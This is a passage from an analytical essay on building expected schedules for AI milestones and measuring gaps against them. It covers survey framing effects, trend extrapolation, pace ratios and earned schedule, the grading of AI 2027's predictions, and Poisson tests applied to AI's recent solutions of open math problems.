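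The average also hides how much forecasters disagree. The 95% confidence interval on the published curves shows how precisely the survey measured the mean, and it is narrow because the survey had 1,714 usable answers on high-level machine intelligence. The range containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. When Adamczewski pooled the questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He therefore shades the middle half of the individual curves, and a tracker could do the same with each forecaster's expected count. That band should be separate from the standard deviation of the count, which would remain even if all the forecasters agreed.

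### The framing effect

AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways and assigns respondents to one of them at random. Half give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half, in the fixed-years framing, give the probability that AI reaches the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for high-level machine intelligence). In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for people asked for years and 34 years away for people asked for probabilities, although the two groups should agree on average because both sets of answers describe points on the same kind of curve.

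The gamma curve from the median answers of people asked for years makes it possible to compare the two groups at the same dates:

| Time from the survey | Curve from people asked for years | Median answer of people asked for probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

For ten milestones with answers like these, the expected number reached after ten years would be 2.4 on one curve and 1 on the other. If AI had reached two by then, it would be behind the first schedule and ahead of the second, even though the same kind of people supplied both.

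The effect also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Zhang and colleagues found that people asked for a number of years gave timelines 57% shorter. Because respondents were randomly assigned, the difference comes from the question and not from who answered it, but random assignment doesn't show which answers are more accurate.

The best way to handle the difference between asking forecasters for years and asking them for probabilities is to ask half of them each way, draw both curves, and use the average as the main schedule, with the original curves shown on either side. AI Impacts' headline forecasts pool the two groups in this way, and their combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, then 24 years away. Pooling requires fitted curves because one person's years can't be averaged directly with another person's probabilities. Adamczewski thinks pooling is necessary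 for a usable result, but that the separate results should also be available.

Comparisons over time should use a single framing. When Grace and colleagues tested whether forecasts had moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, they used only answers from people who were asked for years rather than probabilities. If a tracker has only one kind of answer, its chart should show which kind. A schedule based on asking for years will tend to make AI look slower than one based on asking for probabilities.

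The wording of the milestone can change the forecast even more. The survey asked some people when AI could do all tasks and others when it could do all occupations. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two questions sound almost equivalent. Adamczewski combines them into one headline forecast with a median of 2073. That may be reasonable for summarizing expert opinion, but a tracker should use the forecast whose wording matches the milestone on its list.

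### A curve from a past rate

Without forecasts, the simplest schedule assumes that milestones keep arriving at their past rate. If AI reached n milestones in the past T years, the rate r is n/T, and

expected count at t = N₀ + r(t − t₀)

where N₀ is the count at the starting date t₀. Suppose AI reached 12 milestones in three years, or four a year. The schedule then adds six over the next 18 months.

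If milestones arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With 6 milestones expected, the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4. But the rate is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only 12 past milestones. For a forecast over D years, using a rate r estimated from T years of data, the variance becomes rD(1 + D/T). Here that is 6 × 1.5 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The chart should show a band around the line that widens with time, and the band should be wider still if milestones arrive in clusters. The calculation also assumes that the rate has been constant, which needs a separate test.

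The same formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a date from an amount of progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covers a fifth of the distance in five years, the whole distance takes 25 years at that rate. The median projection was 19 years. But 60% of the respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half, so the straight-line dates were probably too late.

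### A date from a fitted trend

Some milestones are thresholds on a quantity that people already measure, such as revenue or a time horizon. If the quantity doubles every d months and stands at y₀ today, the scheduled date for reaching a threshold Y is

t* = t₀ + d × log₂(Y/y₀)

Lifland and colleagues use this formula to forecast Automated Coder from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume the doubling time applies to uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. His overall median, which also drew on revenue, time horizons and progress relative to *AI 2027*, was six months earlier.

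Other values from the same discussion change the date a lot:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whom Lifland and colleagues suspect of overestimating their speed-up. The present uplift of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of the same company. The 1.04 figure comes from a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The threshold of 32 is the median case in the group's full model. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because the formula uses only the threshold's logarithm. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the entire wait.

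A single date doesn't show the uncertainty in these inputs, so a trend schedule should also include a spread of dates. The usual method is to draw each input at random from its plausible range, calculate the date, and repeat thousands of times. The share of runs that cross the threshold by date t estimates F(t), and a tracker can add it to the sum of probabilities alongside human forecasts. This method assumes that the trend keeps its shape, so the ranges should allow for the trend to change.

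A curve that fits past scores very well can still have the wrong shape. In July 2025, a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test: 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3% and 72.7% over 11 months. The scores rose in almost a straight line, by about 3.5 points a month. Extending that line gives about 83% by the end of August, but the best score that summer was 74.5%. The line would also have passed 100% early in 2026, which is impossible. Fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), keeps the forecast below 100%, but using the first and last of these models it still gives 81% for August, which is far too high.

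### A curve through a scenario's dated points

A scenario gives values at a few dates, and the tracker has to fill in the rest. Between a value yₐ at date tₐ and a value y_b at date t_b, the straight-line schedule is

y(t) = yₐ + (y_b − yₐ) × (t − tₐ)/(t_b − tₐ)

For quantities that grow by a percentage, such as revenue, interpolating the logarithm makes more sense. This gives y(t) = yₐ × (y_b/yₐ) raised to the power (t − tₐ)/(t_b − tₐ). *AI 2027* projected the leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion in 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. If those figures refer to the ends of the years, the expected value for mid-2026 is $36.5 billion on a straight line and about $31.5 billion with steady percentage growth. Annualized revenue of $34 billion at that point would be behind the straight-line schedule but ahead of the percentage-growth one.

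The dated points can be unclear too. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified for "mid 2025". A co-author replied to the July post that he had meant the end of August, but had never said so and thought the middle of the period was also a natural reading. If the curve starts at 72% in early April, when the scenario came out, the scheduled score for 30 June is about 80% if the 85% was due at the end of August, and 85% if it was due that day. The starting point was also in dispute. The post put the best score in April at about 65%, and a commenter noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3% with extra computing power. The schedule required a rise of 13 points from 72%, or 20 points from 65%.

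The same scenario has had several expected curves for time horizons. The AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory it had originally published, which contained an error. In its newer model, a trajectory that matches the scenario's speed reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, compared with three working weeks in the older model.

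A prediction that gives only an end date has no intermediate points from which to draw an expected curve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but expresses a wish for intermediate ones too. The post therefore describes what progress through 2027 would need to look like for the prediction to be likely. Anyone tracking such a forecast has to do the same, so the expected curve depends partly on the tracker's own assumptions.

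A scenario also has no probabilities, so a tracker can't calculate a standard deviation from it. One option is to draw a curve for every reasonable reading of its dates and starting values and shade the area between them. The shaded area shows how ambiguous the schedule is, but a tracker needs the authors' separate forecasts to show how confident they were. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said AI 2027's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published.

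Putting milestones at their most likely dates, roughly as *AI 2027* did, can raise the curve far above the expected count. On the gamma curve for high-level machine intelligence, the most likely arrival time is about 8.5 years after the survey, but the chance of arrival by then is only 20%. A scenario that put ten such milestones at their most likely dates would schedule all ten by then, while the underlying forecasts would imply an expected count of two.

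## Measuring the gap in milestones, months and pace

The distance between AI's progress and an expected curve can be given as a number of milestones, a length of time or a ratio of speeds. Let N be the number of milestones AI has reached by date t, E(t) the number expected by then, and t₀ the date the schedule starts. Let S be the scheduled date for N, the date when the expected curve reaches N. Then

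count gap = N − E(t)

time gap = S − t

pace ratio = (S − t₀)/(t − t₀)

AI is ahead of schedule if the gaps are positive and the pace ratio is above 1. The pace ratio equals 1 + (time gap)/(t − t₀), so anyone who knows when the schedule started can convert between the time gap and the pace ratio.

The invented list of five milestones had an expected count of 2.5 at the end of 2026 and 3.2 at the end of 2027. Suppose AI has reached three of them by the end of 2026. The count gap is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the expected count rises evenly by 0.7 during 2027, it reaches 3 after 0.5/0.7 of the year, so the time gap is about 8.6 months. The pace ratio also depends on when the schedule started. If it started at the end of 2024, AI has covered 32.6 months of the schedule in 24 months, a ratio of 1.36. If it started at the end of 2025, AI has covered 20.6 months in 12, a ratio of 1.71.

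A lead of 8.6 months, or half a milestone, is well within the range of chance. The standard deviation of the count was 0.92 if the milestones are independent and about 1.3 if they are moderately correlated, so the lead is roughly half a standard deviation or less. At the same slope, one standard deviation is about 16 months even in the independent case.

The list is also too short to measure a gap of a few months, because AI can reach two or three milestones but not two and a half. If the curve rose by 0.7 during 2026 as well, reaching only two would have put AI 8.6 months behind, so every possible result is at least 8.6 months from the schedule. On a list ten times as long with the same mix of probabilities, each milestone would change the gap by only 1.7 months.

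### Flat and steep stretches

The time gap is roughly the count gap divided by the slope of the expected curve, so the two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose AI is ten milestones behind on a list with two scheduled per month, and one behind on a list with one scheduled per year. The first list has the larger count gap, but its time gap is five months, compared with a year for the second.

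Time horizons give a more realistic example. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that version, an AI with half the scheduled time horizon is 4.5 months late at the first doubling, but only 1.7 months late at the tenth, from 128 hours to 256.

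The time gap can be misleading where the curve is flat. For example, a scenario might schedule its twelfth milestone for January and its thirteenth for July. If AI reaches the twelfth on time and still has twelve in June, the count gap is zero, but the formula puts AI five months behind because the curve reached twelve in January. Two reasonable fixes are to compare the date AI reached the twelfth milestone with its scheduled date, which gives a gap of zero, and to draw a sloping line between the two scheduled dates instead of a step.

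The time gap can also be undefined. An expected count made from probabilities never reaches the length of the list, because there is always some chance that a milestone hasn't happened. If AI reached all five milestones on the invented list, the count gap could still be calculated, but the time gap could not, because the schedule would have no date for five milestones.

### Earned schedule

The count gap has its own weakness at the end of a list, which project managers found long ago. In earned value management, a standard way to monitor large projects, every piece of work has a budgeted cost. Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work finished so far, and planned value is the budgeted cost of the work that should be finished by now. Managers subtract planned value from earned value to get the schedule variance, or divide earned value by planned value to get the schedule performance index.

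*The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* points out that earned value approaches planned value as the last activities finish, so the schedule variance goes to zero and the index to 1, even if the project is late. For example, a ten-month project that takes thirteen months ends with both measures indicating that it was on schedule.

The same thing would happen with a fixed list of AI milestones. Suppose a scenario schedules 20 milestones by the end of 2027 and AI reaches the twentieth in 2031. The count gap is then zero, and anyone who looks only at that number will think the scenario was right.

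Walt Lipke's earned schedule method avoids this by measuring horizontally. It finds the month in the plan by which the project should have finished the amount of work it has now finished. If C is the last month whose planned value the project has fully earned, then

earned schedule = C + (earned value − planned value at C)/(planned value at C + 1 − planned value at C)

When the project ends after thirteen months, its earned schedule is ten months. It is three months late, and its ratio of earned schedule to actual time is 10/13, or 0.77. This ratio is the same as the pace ratio, and the fraction in the formula is the same interpolation that gave 8.6 months for the five milestones.

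In *Earned Schedule 10 Years Later Analyzing Military Programs*, Crumrine and Ritschel compared the two methods on US weapons programs and found earned schedule more timely and accurate. This is some reason to prefer the horizontal measure for AI too. But a weapons program starts with a plan of all the work and a definite end point, while a list of AI milestones only samples what AI might do.

Earned schedule is one of several ways to turn a vertical gap into months. *Linear Methods for Estimating Schedule Time Earned* shows that these methods differ only in the rate they use for the conversion, and proposes another that uses only the part of the curve responsible for the gap. The choice of rate matters when the curve bends. If the five-milestone curve began at zero at the end of 2024, it rose by an average of 1.25 milestones a year to reach 2.5. At that average rate, a lead of half a milestone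 equals 4.8 months, instead of 8.6 at the local rate. The local rate is better here because the remaining milestones are scheduled to arrive more slowly than the earlier ones.

### The individual grades for *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project used pace ratios to grade its own scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The 65% estimate was based on 15 predictions, whose results varied widely.

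A straight line between the scenario's SWE-bench Verified scores runs from 72% in April 2025 to 85% at the end of August. The best actual score that summer was 74.5%, which the line reaches at the end of April, so AI had covered about one month of the schedule in five months. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation also came about four months late. It was scheduled for less than three months after the start, so the pace ratio is only about 0.4.

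Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the scheduled $18 billion. Assuming steady percentage growth through 2026, revenue was expected to reach $20 billion about five weeks into that year, so the 11% lead equals only a little over a month.

| Prediction | Time gap | Pace ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of August 2025 | −4 months | 0.19 |
| $500 billion valuation | −4 months | about 0.4 |
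| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | +1 month | 1.13 |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research, end of 2025 | about −9 months | close to 0 |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's central trajectory | less than +1 month | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published curve | −3 months | 0.66 |

The AI Futures Project published the two time-horizon ratios. The other ratios follow from the reported values and the formulas above, so they may differ somewhat from the figures in the group's spreadsheet.

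The SWE-bench ratio depends heavily on the starting score, which is disputed, and on the grading date. With a starting score of 65% instead of 72%, AI gained 9.5 of the 20 points required, for a ratio of 0.48. At the end of 2025, the best score was 81%, a gain of 9 of the 13 points required from 72%. This means AI made about three and a half months of scheduled progress in nine months, for a ratio of 0.38, twice the August ratio.

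An earlier check of the scenario shows how unstable the ratio can be in the first few months. In July 2025, three and a half months after *AI 2027* was published, the best score on OSWorld, a computer-use test, had risen from 38% to 45%, while the scenario predicted 65%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* guessed that the scenario's two benchmark predictions might take six months to come true instead of three. Stretching the whole timeline by the same factor of two moved self-improving AI from June 2027 to 2029. The post called this highly speculative and warned that a one-month delay in releasing a model could change the estimate.

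By October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported a much more favorable result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified on 29 September, with extra computing power, and the post concluded that the August predictions were late by "weeks, not months". A commenter replied that August had been only about four months away when the scenario came out, so a delay of a month meant progress was 20 to 25% slower than predicted. Both descriptions are fair, since the first measures a time gap and the second a ratio of pace. Another commenter considered only the gain since May, which was 1.8 points in four months. At that rate, the model would take almost seven more months to reach the predicted 85%, which made progress over 60% slower than predicted.

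The same one-month delay has very different implications depending on when it happens:

| Months since the schedule started | Pace ratio if AI is one month behind | When an event scheduled for month 21 would happen at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.67 | month 31.5 |
| 6 | 0.83 | month 25.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | month 22.1 |

In the first half year, the time gap is safer to report than the pace ratio, because a pace ratio from that period mostly depends on which companies happened to release a model just before the deadline.

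### A late start or a slow pace

The worst result in the table is the uplift for AI software research as a whole, a broader measure than coding uplift. *AI 2027* predicted it would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. Uplift is very hard to observe. In METR's randomized trial of open-source developers using early-2025 AI tools, tasks took longer when the developers could use AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated a median speed-up of 2 for their coding. The AI Futures Project thinks a coding speed-up of that size implies much less than 2 for AI research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for computing power.

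After publishing the scenario, the group lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. Because that original estimate was too high, the formula gives a pace ratio close to zero for the nine months in between, even though uplift rose during 2025.

A pace ratio can't distinguish a late start from slow progress, because it divides all the lateness by the time elapsed. Suppose uplift is nine months behind and from then on rises as fast as the scenario depicts. The time gap stays at −9 months, but the pace ratio is 0 after nine months, 0.5 after 18 and 0.67 after 27, so AI appears to be accelerating even though it is moving at the scheduled speed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its downward revision made pace less natural for uplift than for the other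 measures, though it still considered reality behind schedule.

Calculating the pace over only a recent period shows how fast AI is now moving relative to the schedule. If AI covered six months of the schedule in the last six months, its current pace is 1, regardless of its earlier pace. The calculation requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and each measurement of uplift is very uncertain.

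### Combining 15 predictions into one number

The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined the individual results. It sorted the predictions into categories, such as compute (the computing power available to AI companies), and aggregated the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Aggregating the individual predictions without categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

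The difference comes mostly from compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Compute has 47% of the weight in a simple average of the predictions, but would have 17% if they were grouped into, say, six equally weighted categories. It has even more influence on the median, which is the eighth highest of the 15 predictions. If all seven compute predictions were close to pace, one more good result would be enough to make the median high.

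The 15 predictions averaged 75%. If the seven compute predictions averaged between 90% and 100%, the other eight averaged between 53% and 62%. So even the 65% headline figure may somewhat overstate AI's progress outside compute.

The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because most of its uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and it can track signs of capability directly. This is a good argument for giving compute less weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight the other categories should have. A category with one prediction counts as much as one with seven, so a single unlucky benchmark or revised guess about uplift can move the total a lot. Some weighting is unavoidable, and it's best to choose it before grading, since a group that sees all four answers first can pick the one it likes.

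Dates forecast from a mean of pace ratios also tend to be too early when the measures disagree, unless the fast measures can make up for the slow ones. Suppose one measure runs at a pace of 0.5 and another at 1. Their mean is 0.75, which puts an event scheduled for month 21 in month 28. But the slow measure reaches its month-21 value in month 42 and the other in month 21, and the average of those dates is month 31.5. If the event needs both measures to reach those values, it can't happen before month 42.

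### Two curves for the same time horizon

The time-horizon ratio was 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which of the AI Futures Project's two curves is used as the schedule. The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains how it came to have two curves.

The curve on the *AI 2027* website was a simplified illustration, not an output of the timelines model. Lifland had planned to use a trajectory from the model but ran out of time before publication. In the curve, each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before. Because of a bug, the code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead. Doubling the logarithm is a much bigger step, for example from 16 times some starting length to 256 times. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than almost all of the model's trajectories but ended up in a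 similar place at the start of 2027.

For the central trajectory, the group took the simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and picked the one closest to the rest. This trajectory rises more slowly in 2025 than the published one and catches up later. By the end of 2025, actual AI progress was slightly ahead of the central trajectory but well behind the published one. The 1.04 figure also includes an adjustment for METR's change to its task set.

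The two curves converge in early 2027, so the two pace ratios will tend to converge too. An AI that followed the central trajectory exactly would seem slow against the published curve in 2025, then seem to speed up throughout 2026. Anyone using the published curve could mistake this for acceleration.

Which curve to use depends on the question. The published curve, including its bug, is the right comparison for judging whether the public prediction was accurate. The central trajectory is better for estimating when a superhuman coder will arrive, because it shows the model's actual projection up to March 2027. The group's newer model would have given a ratio between those from the two curves.

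The error also affected how people interpreted the evidence in 2025. Soon after publication, new OpenAI models were close to the published curve, and members of the group cited this as early support for their forecast. The group later argued that it had understated its case, since the same results were well ahead of the central trajectory.

The measured pace also depends on the starting date. The model's 15-minute starting horizon came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, but the simulations started from the model's publication on 1 April. GPT-5 reached 26 minutes on 7 August, an increase of about 0.8 of a doubling. That is one doubling every seven months counting from February, or about every 5.3 months counting from April. The AI Futures Project calculated about four months from April because it used 3.2 months for a period that was actually 4.2. Compared with a schedule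 of one doubling every 4.5 months, the pace ratio is 0.65 from February and 0.85 from April.

### What changed between February and August

The group's August 2026 range was 70 to 90%, with a working figure of 75%. Some of the change since February may well reflect faster AI progress, but the group also changed what it was grading.

It removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. It also left out a prediction about the computing power of China's leading AI company because there was too little data. It made separate uplift estimates for publicly available AI and for the AI that companies use internally, whereas in February it had graded a single estimate against both of the scenario's figures.

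Dropping a bad result can raise the average considerably. If six equally weighted categories average 65% and one of them, SWE-bench, is at 19%, removing it raises the average to 74%, although nothing about AI has changed. Removing compute predictions that were on pace would have lowered the average, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the increase came from the changes in method.

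A tracker has good reason to remove old predictions, because the result for mid-2025 is final and is weak evidence of how fast AI was moving in the summer of 2026. But a tracker that removes them should publish a figure for the original list and one for the current list, and recalculate the earlier grading on the current list. Otherwise readers cannot compare the two dates.

One measure that stayed in was public salience, or how important the public considers AI, as measured by a particular survey. This was the scenario's largest error because the survey showed no increase, and the group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. Salience may matter for the politics in *AI 2027*, but it does not measure AI's capabilities. Estimates of when AI will automate coding would be better without it, and leaving it out would raise the measured pace.

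A single pace figure also leaves out predictions that were wrong about something other than speed, such as the size of the leading company's lead. In the scenario, that company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In February, the AI Futures Project thought the real lead among the top American companies was two months at most.

### Projecting dates from a pace ratio

To project a date, divide the scheduled time from the start by the pace ratio:

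projected date = t₀ + (scheduled date − t₀)/pace ratio

*AI 2027* depicts a takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. The scenario starts in April 2025, so the takeoff begins after 21 months and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, in June 2029. The takeoff would last more than 18 months instead of 12.

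The four ways of aggregating the February results give quite different dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% (median of individual predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% (mean of individual predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 66% (highest category figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% (lowest category figure) | April 2028 | December 2029 |

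Changing only the average moves the start by 11 months and the end by 17. The August projection used the same formula to move Automated Coder from its scheduled date at the start of 2027 to mid-2027. At a pace of 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, Automated Coder would arrive in early 2028.

The calculation assumes that the average pace so far will continue and that lateness comes from slow progress, not a late start. If AI were nine months late in every respect but moving at the scheduled speed, the takeoff would run from October 2027 to October 2028. It would start only about two months earlier than in the 65% projection but end about eight months earlier, because a delay postpones the takeoff without making it longer.

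The assumption is weakest for the takeoff, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up research further. Nothing measured in 2025 shows how fast this process would go, because it had barely started in the scenario by then. In the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027*, its author worried that small early delays could compound if progress depends on AI reaching certain capability thresholds at certain times, but doubted that this mattered much so far, because the scenario had no large speed-up of research in 2025.

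The AI Futures Project adjusted the stretched dates because, in February, it expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow down, and both contribute to AI progress. The group first set its newer model so that the takeoff matched the stretched dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research on computer hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

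Even the adjusted start was earlier than the authors' own forecasts at the time. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder forecast only one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. That small adjustment seems sensible because the method depends so much on the choice of measures and averages.

Later evidence also counts against a constant pace. In November 2026, 19 months after the start, the group estimated that AI's speed-up of AI development was five months ahead of the scenario. That implies a pace ratio of 24/19, or about 1.26. In February, the same kind of measure had been the furthest behind.

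## Testing whether a past rate can serve as the schedule

A tracker can test for stationarity before extrapolating any trend. Counts and scores need different tests because a constant rate means something different for each.

For counts, it means a Poisson process, the model behind the band around the past-rate line. If a period brings m milestones on average, the probability that it brings exactly k is

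P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

At a rate of four milestones a year, a six-month period has two on average, but there is a 14% chance of none and a 5% chance of five or more. Anyone tracking milestones should therefore expect some half-years with none and some with many, even if the rate never changes.

For scores, a constant trend usually means a steady doubling time. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold each year, so its curve bends upward on an ordinary chart even if the doubling time never changes. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a steady doubling time gives a straight line, which gets steeper only if the doubling time shortens.

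### Comparing periods and dates

The simplest test for counts is to split the record into two equal periods and compare them. Suppose AI reached 12 milestones in three years, in months 2, 7, 11, 16, 20, 23, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34 and 35. Four fall in the first half and eight in the second. This is only weak evidence that the rate rose, because at a constant rate each milestone is equally likely to fall in either half, and 12 coin tosses give eight or more heads 19% of the time. With 120 milestones split 40 and 80, the chance would be less than 1 in 1,000.

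If the periods differ in length, the probability of one half is replaced by the later period's share of the total time.

Splitting the record in half ignores most of the information in the dates. The Laplace trend test, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, uses all of them. It compares the average date with the midpoint of the period. For n milestones at times t₁ to tₙ in a period of length T,

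U = (average of the tᵢ − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

If the rate is constant, U roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A large positive value means the milestones are bunched toward the end. In the example, the average date is month 22, the midpoint is month 18 and T/√(12n) is 3 months, so U is about 1.33. A constant rate gives a value at least that high about 9% of the time. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than the 19% from the split, but it is still weak.

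A test on a short list of milestones can easily miss a real change in the rate. If the rate doubled halfway through the period and AI reached 12 milestones, the coin-toss test would detect the change only 18% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Finding no significant change in a dozen milestones is therefore only weak evidence that the rate is constant.

Both tests also assume that milestones arrive independently. If they always arrived in batches of three, the 12 dates would provide about as much information as four independent dates, and U would shrink to 0.77. Running either test the week after a spectacular result makes acceleration look more likely than it is, because the period then ends with a cluster. Testing on dates fixed in advance, such as the end of every June and December, avoids this bias.

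### The 100 most-discussed open problems

In mathematics, the rate at which prominent open problems are resolved has risen so sharply that no subtle test is needed to detect the change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at when the top 100 were resolved. In the six months before the start of December 2026, 32 of them were resolved, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

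At most 31 problems in 34 years is a rate of about 0.9 a year, or fewer than 0.5 in six months. Even the record year's rate of four a year would give only two in six months. With an average of two, the Poisson probability of 32 or more is about 2 in 10²⁷.

The record year's rate is too low to plausibly explain the 32 solutions, even if many of them are disputed. If a skeptic threw out three quarters of them, the chance of getting the remaining eight at that rate would still be only about 0.1%. The count is also implausible if problems are solved in batches. With ten problems in every batch, the same rate would produce an average of 0.2 batches in six months. Reaching 32 would take four batches, which has a chance of about 1 in 18,000.

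The old rate is therefore useless as a schedule for 2027, but the same data are much less useful for choosing a replacement. Thirty-two problems in six months is 64 a year, and chance variation alone gives a 95% range of 44 to 90. That range assumes the rate was constant within the six months, which it may not have been. If, hypothetically, 28 of the 32 had come in the last three months, the latest rate would be 112 a year. Such rates also can't last long, because the list has 100 problems and at most 68 remain. At 64 a year, those would run out in about 13 months.

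### What makes a count jump

The count can jump because AI has improved or because more people are using it on the listed problems. The second happened with Left to Solve, a website that opened on 26 November 2026 and lets anyone assign an AI agent to one of tens of thousands of open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that the site listed 2,616 as solved by the following Monday. Many were minor questions from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and some of the proofs answered a misstated question. The contributors used AI subscriptions they already had, so AI's abilities had hardly changed since the week before. At that weekend's rate, the site would list around 200,000 solutions a year, which is more than its total number of problems.

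Companies also decide when to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI said in September that its models had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems at once. A monthly count by publication date would show a spike in October, although the work took weeks. For a test of the rate, these 372 results are closer to one event than to 372 independent ones.

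A past rate can also mislead if AI solves the easiest problems first, because the count rises quickly when AI first becomes good enough for a large group of them and then slows when only the harder ones are left. The evidence doesn't support one version of this worry, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

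A harder case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi argues that until then it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. This is good evidence that AI can solve more than the easy problems, but much weaker evidence of how fast it will solve the remaining ones, which have resisted attempts so far.

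With a finite list, the number of new solutions also tends to fall as fewer problems remain. Suppose all 100 problems were open at the start of the six months and each had the same 32% chance of being solved in that time. If that chance stays the same, about 22 more will be solved in the next six months and about 15 in the six months after that. The number solved per period would fall by about half in a year, even though AI was as good at solving each remaining problem as before. A better measure is the number solved divided by the number still open at the start of each period.

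Refilling the list keeps it from running out but changes what is on it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by importance, in dated editions. None of the 500 entries in the edition of 6 October had an accepted full solution, because problems resolved since earlier editions are kept separately with their old ranks. Someone who moves to each new edition will always have about 500 unsolved problems, but the replacements come from further down the ranking. Keeping one edition fixes the list, but its unsolved problems gradually run out.

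New problems do appear, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes good conjectures as a limited resource that mathematicians replenish slowly, partly by struggling with old ones. If AI resolves conjectures without that struggle, the supply could shrink. This is an opinion about the future of the field, but a schedule that extends a high solution rate for several years needs an assumption about where the problems will come from.

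### Success rates and calendar rates

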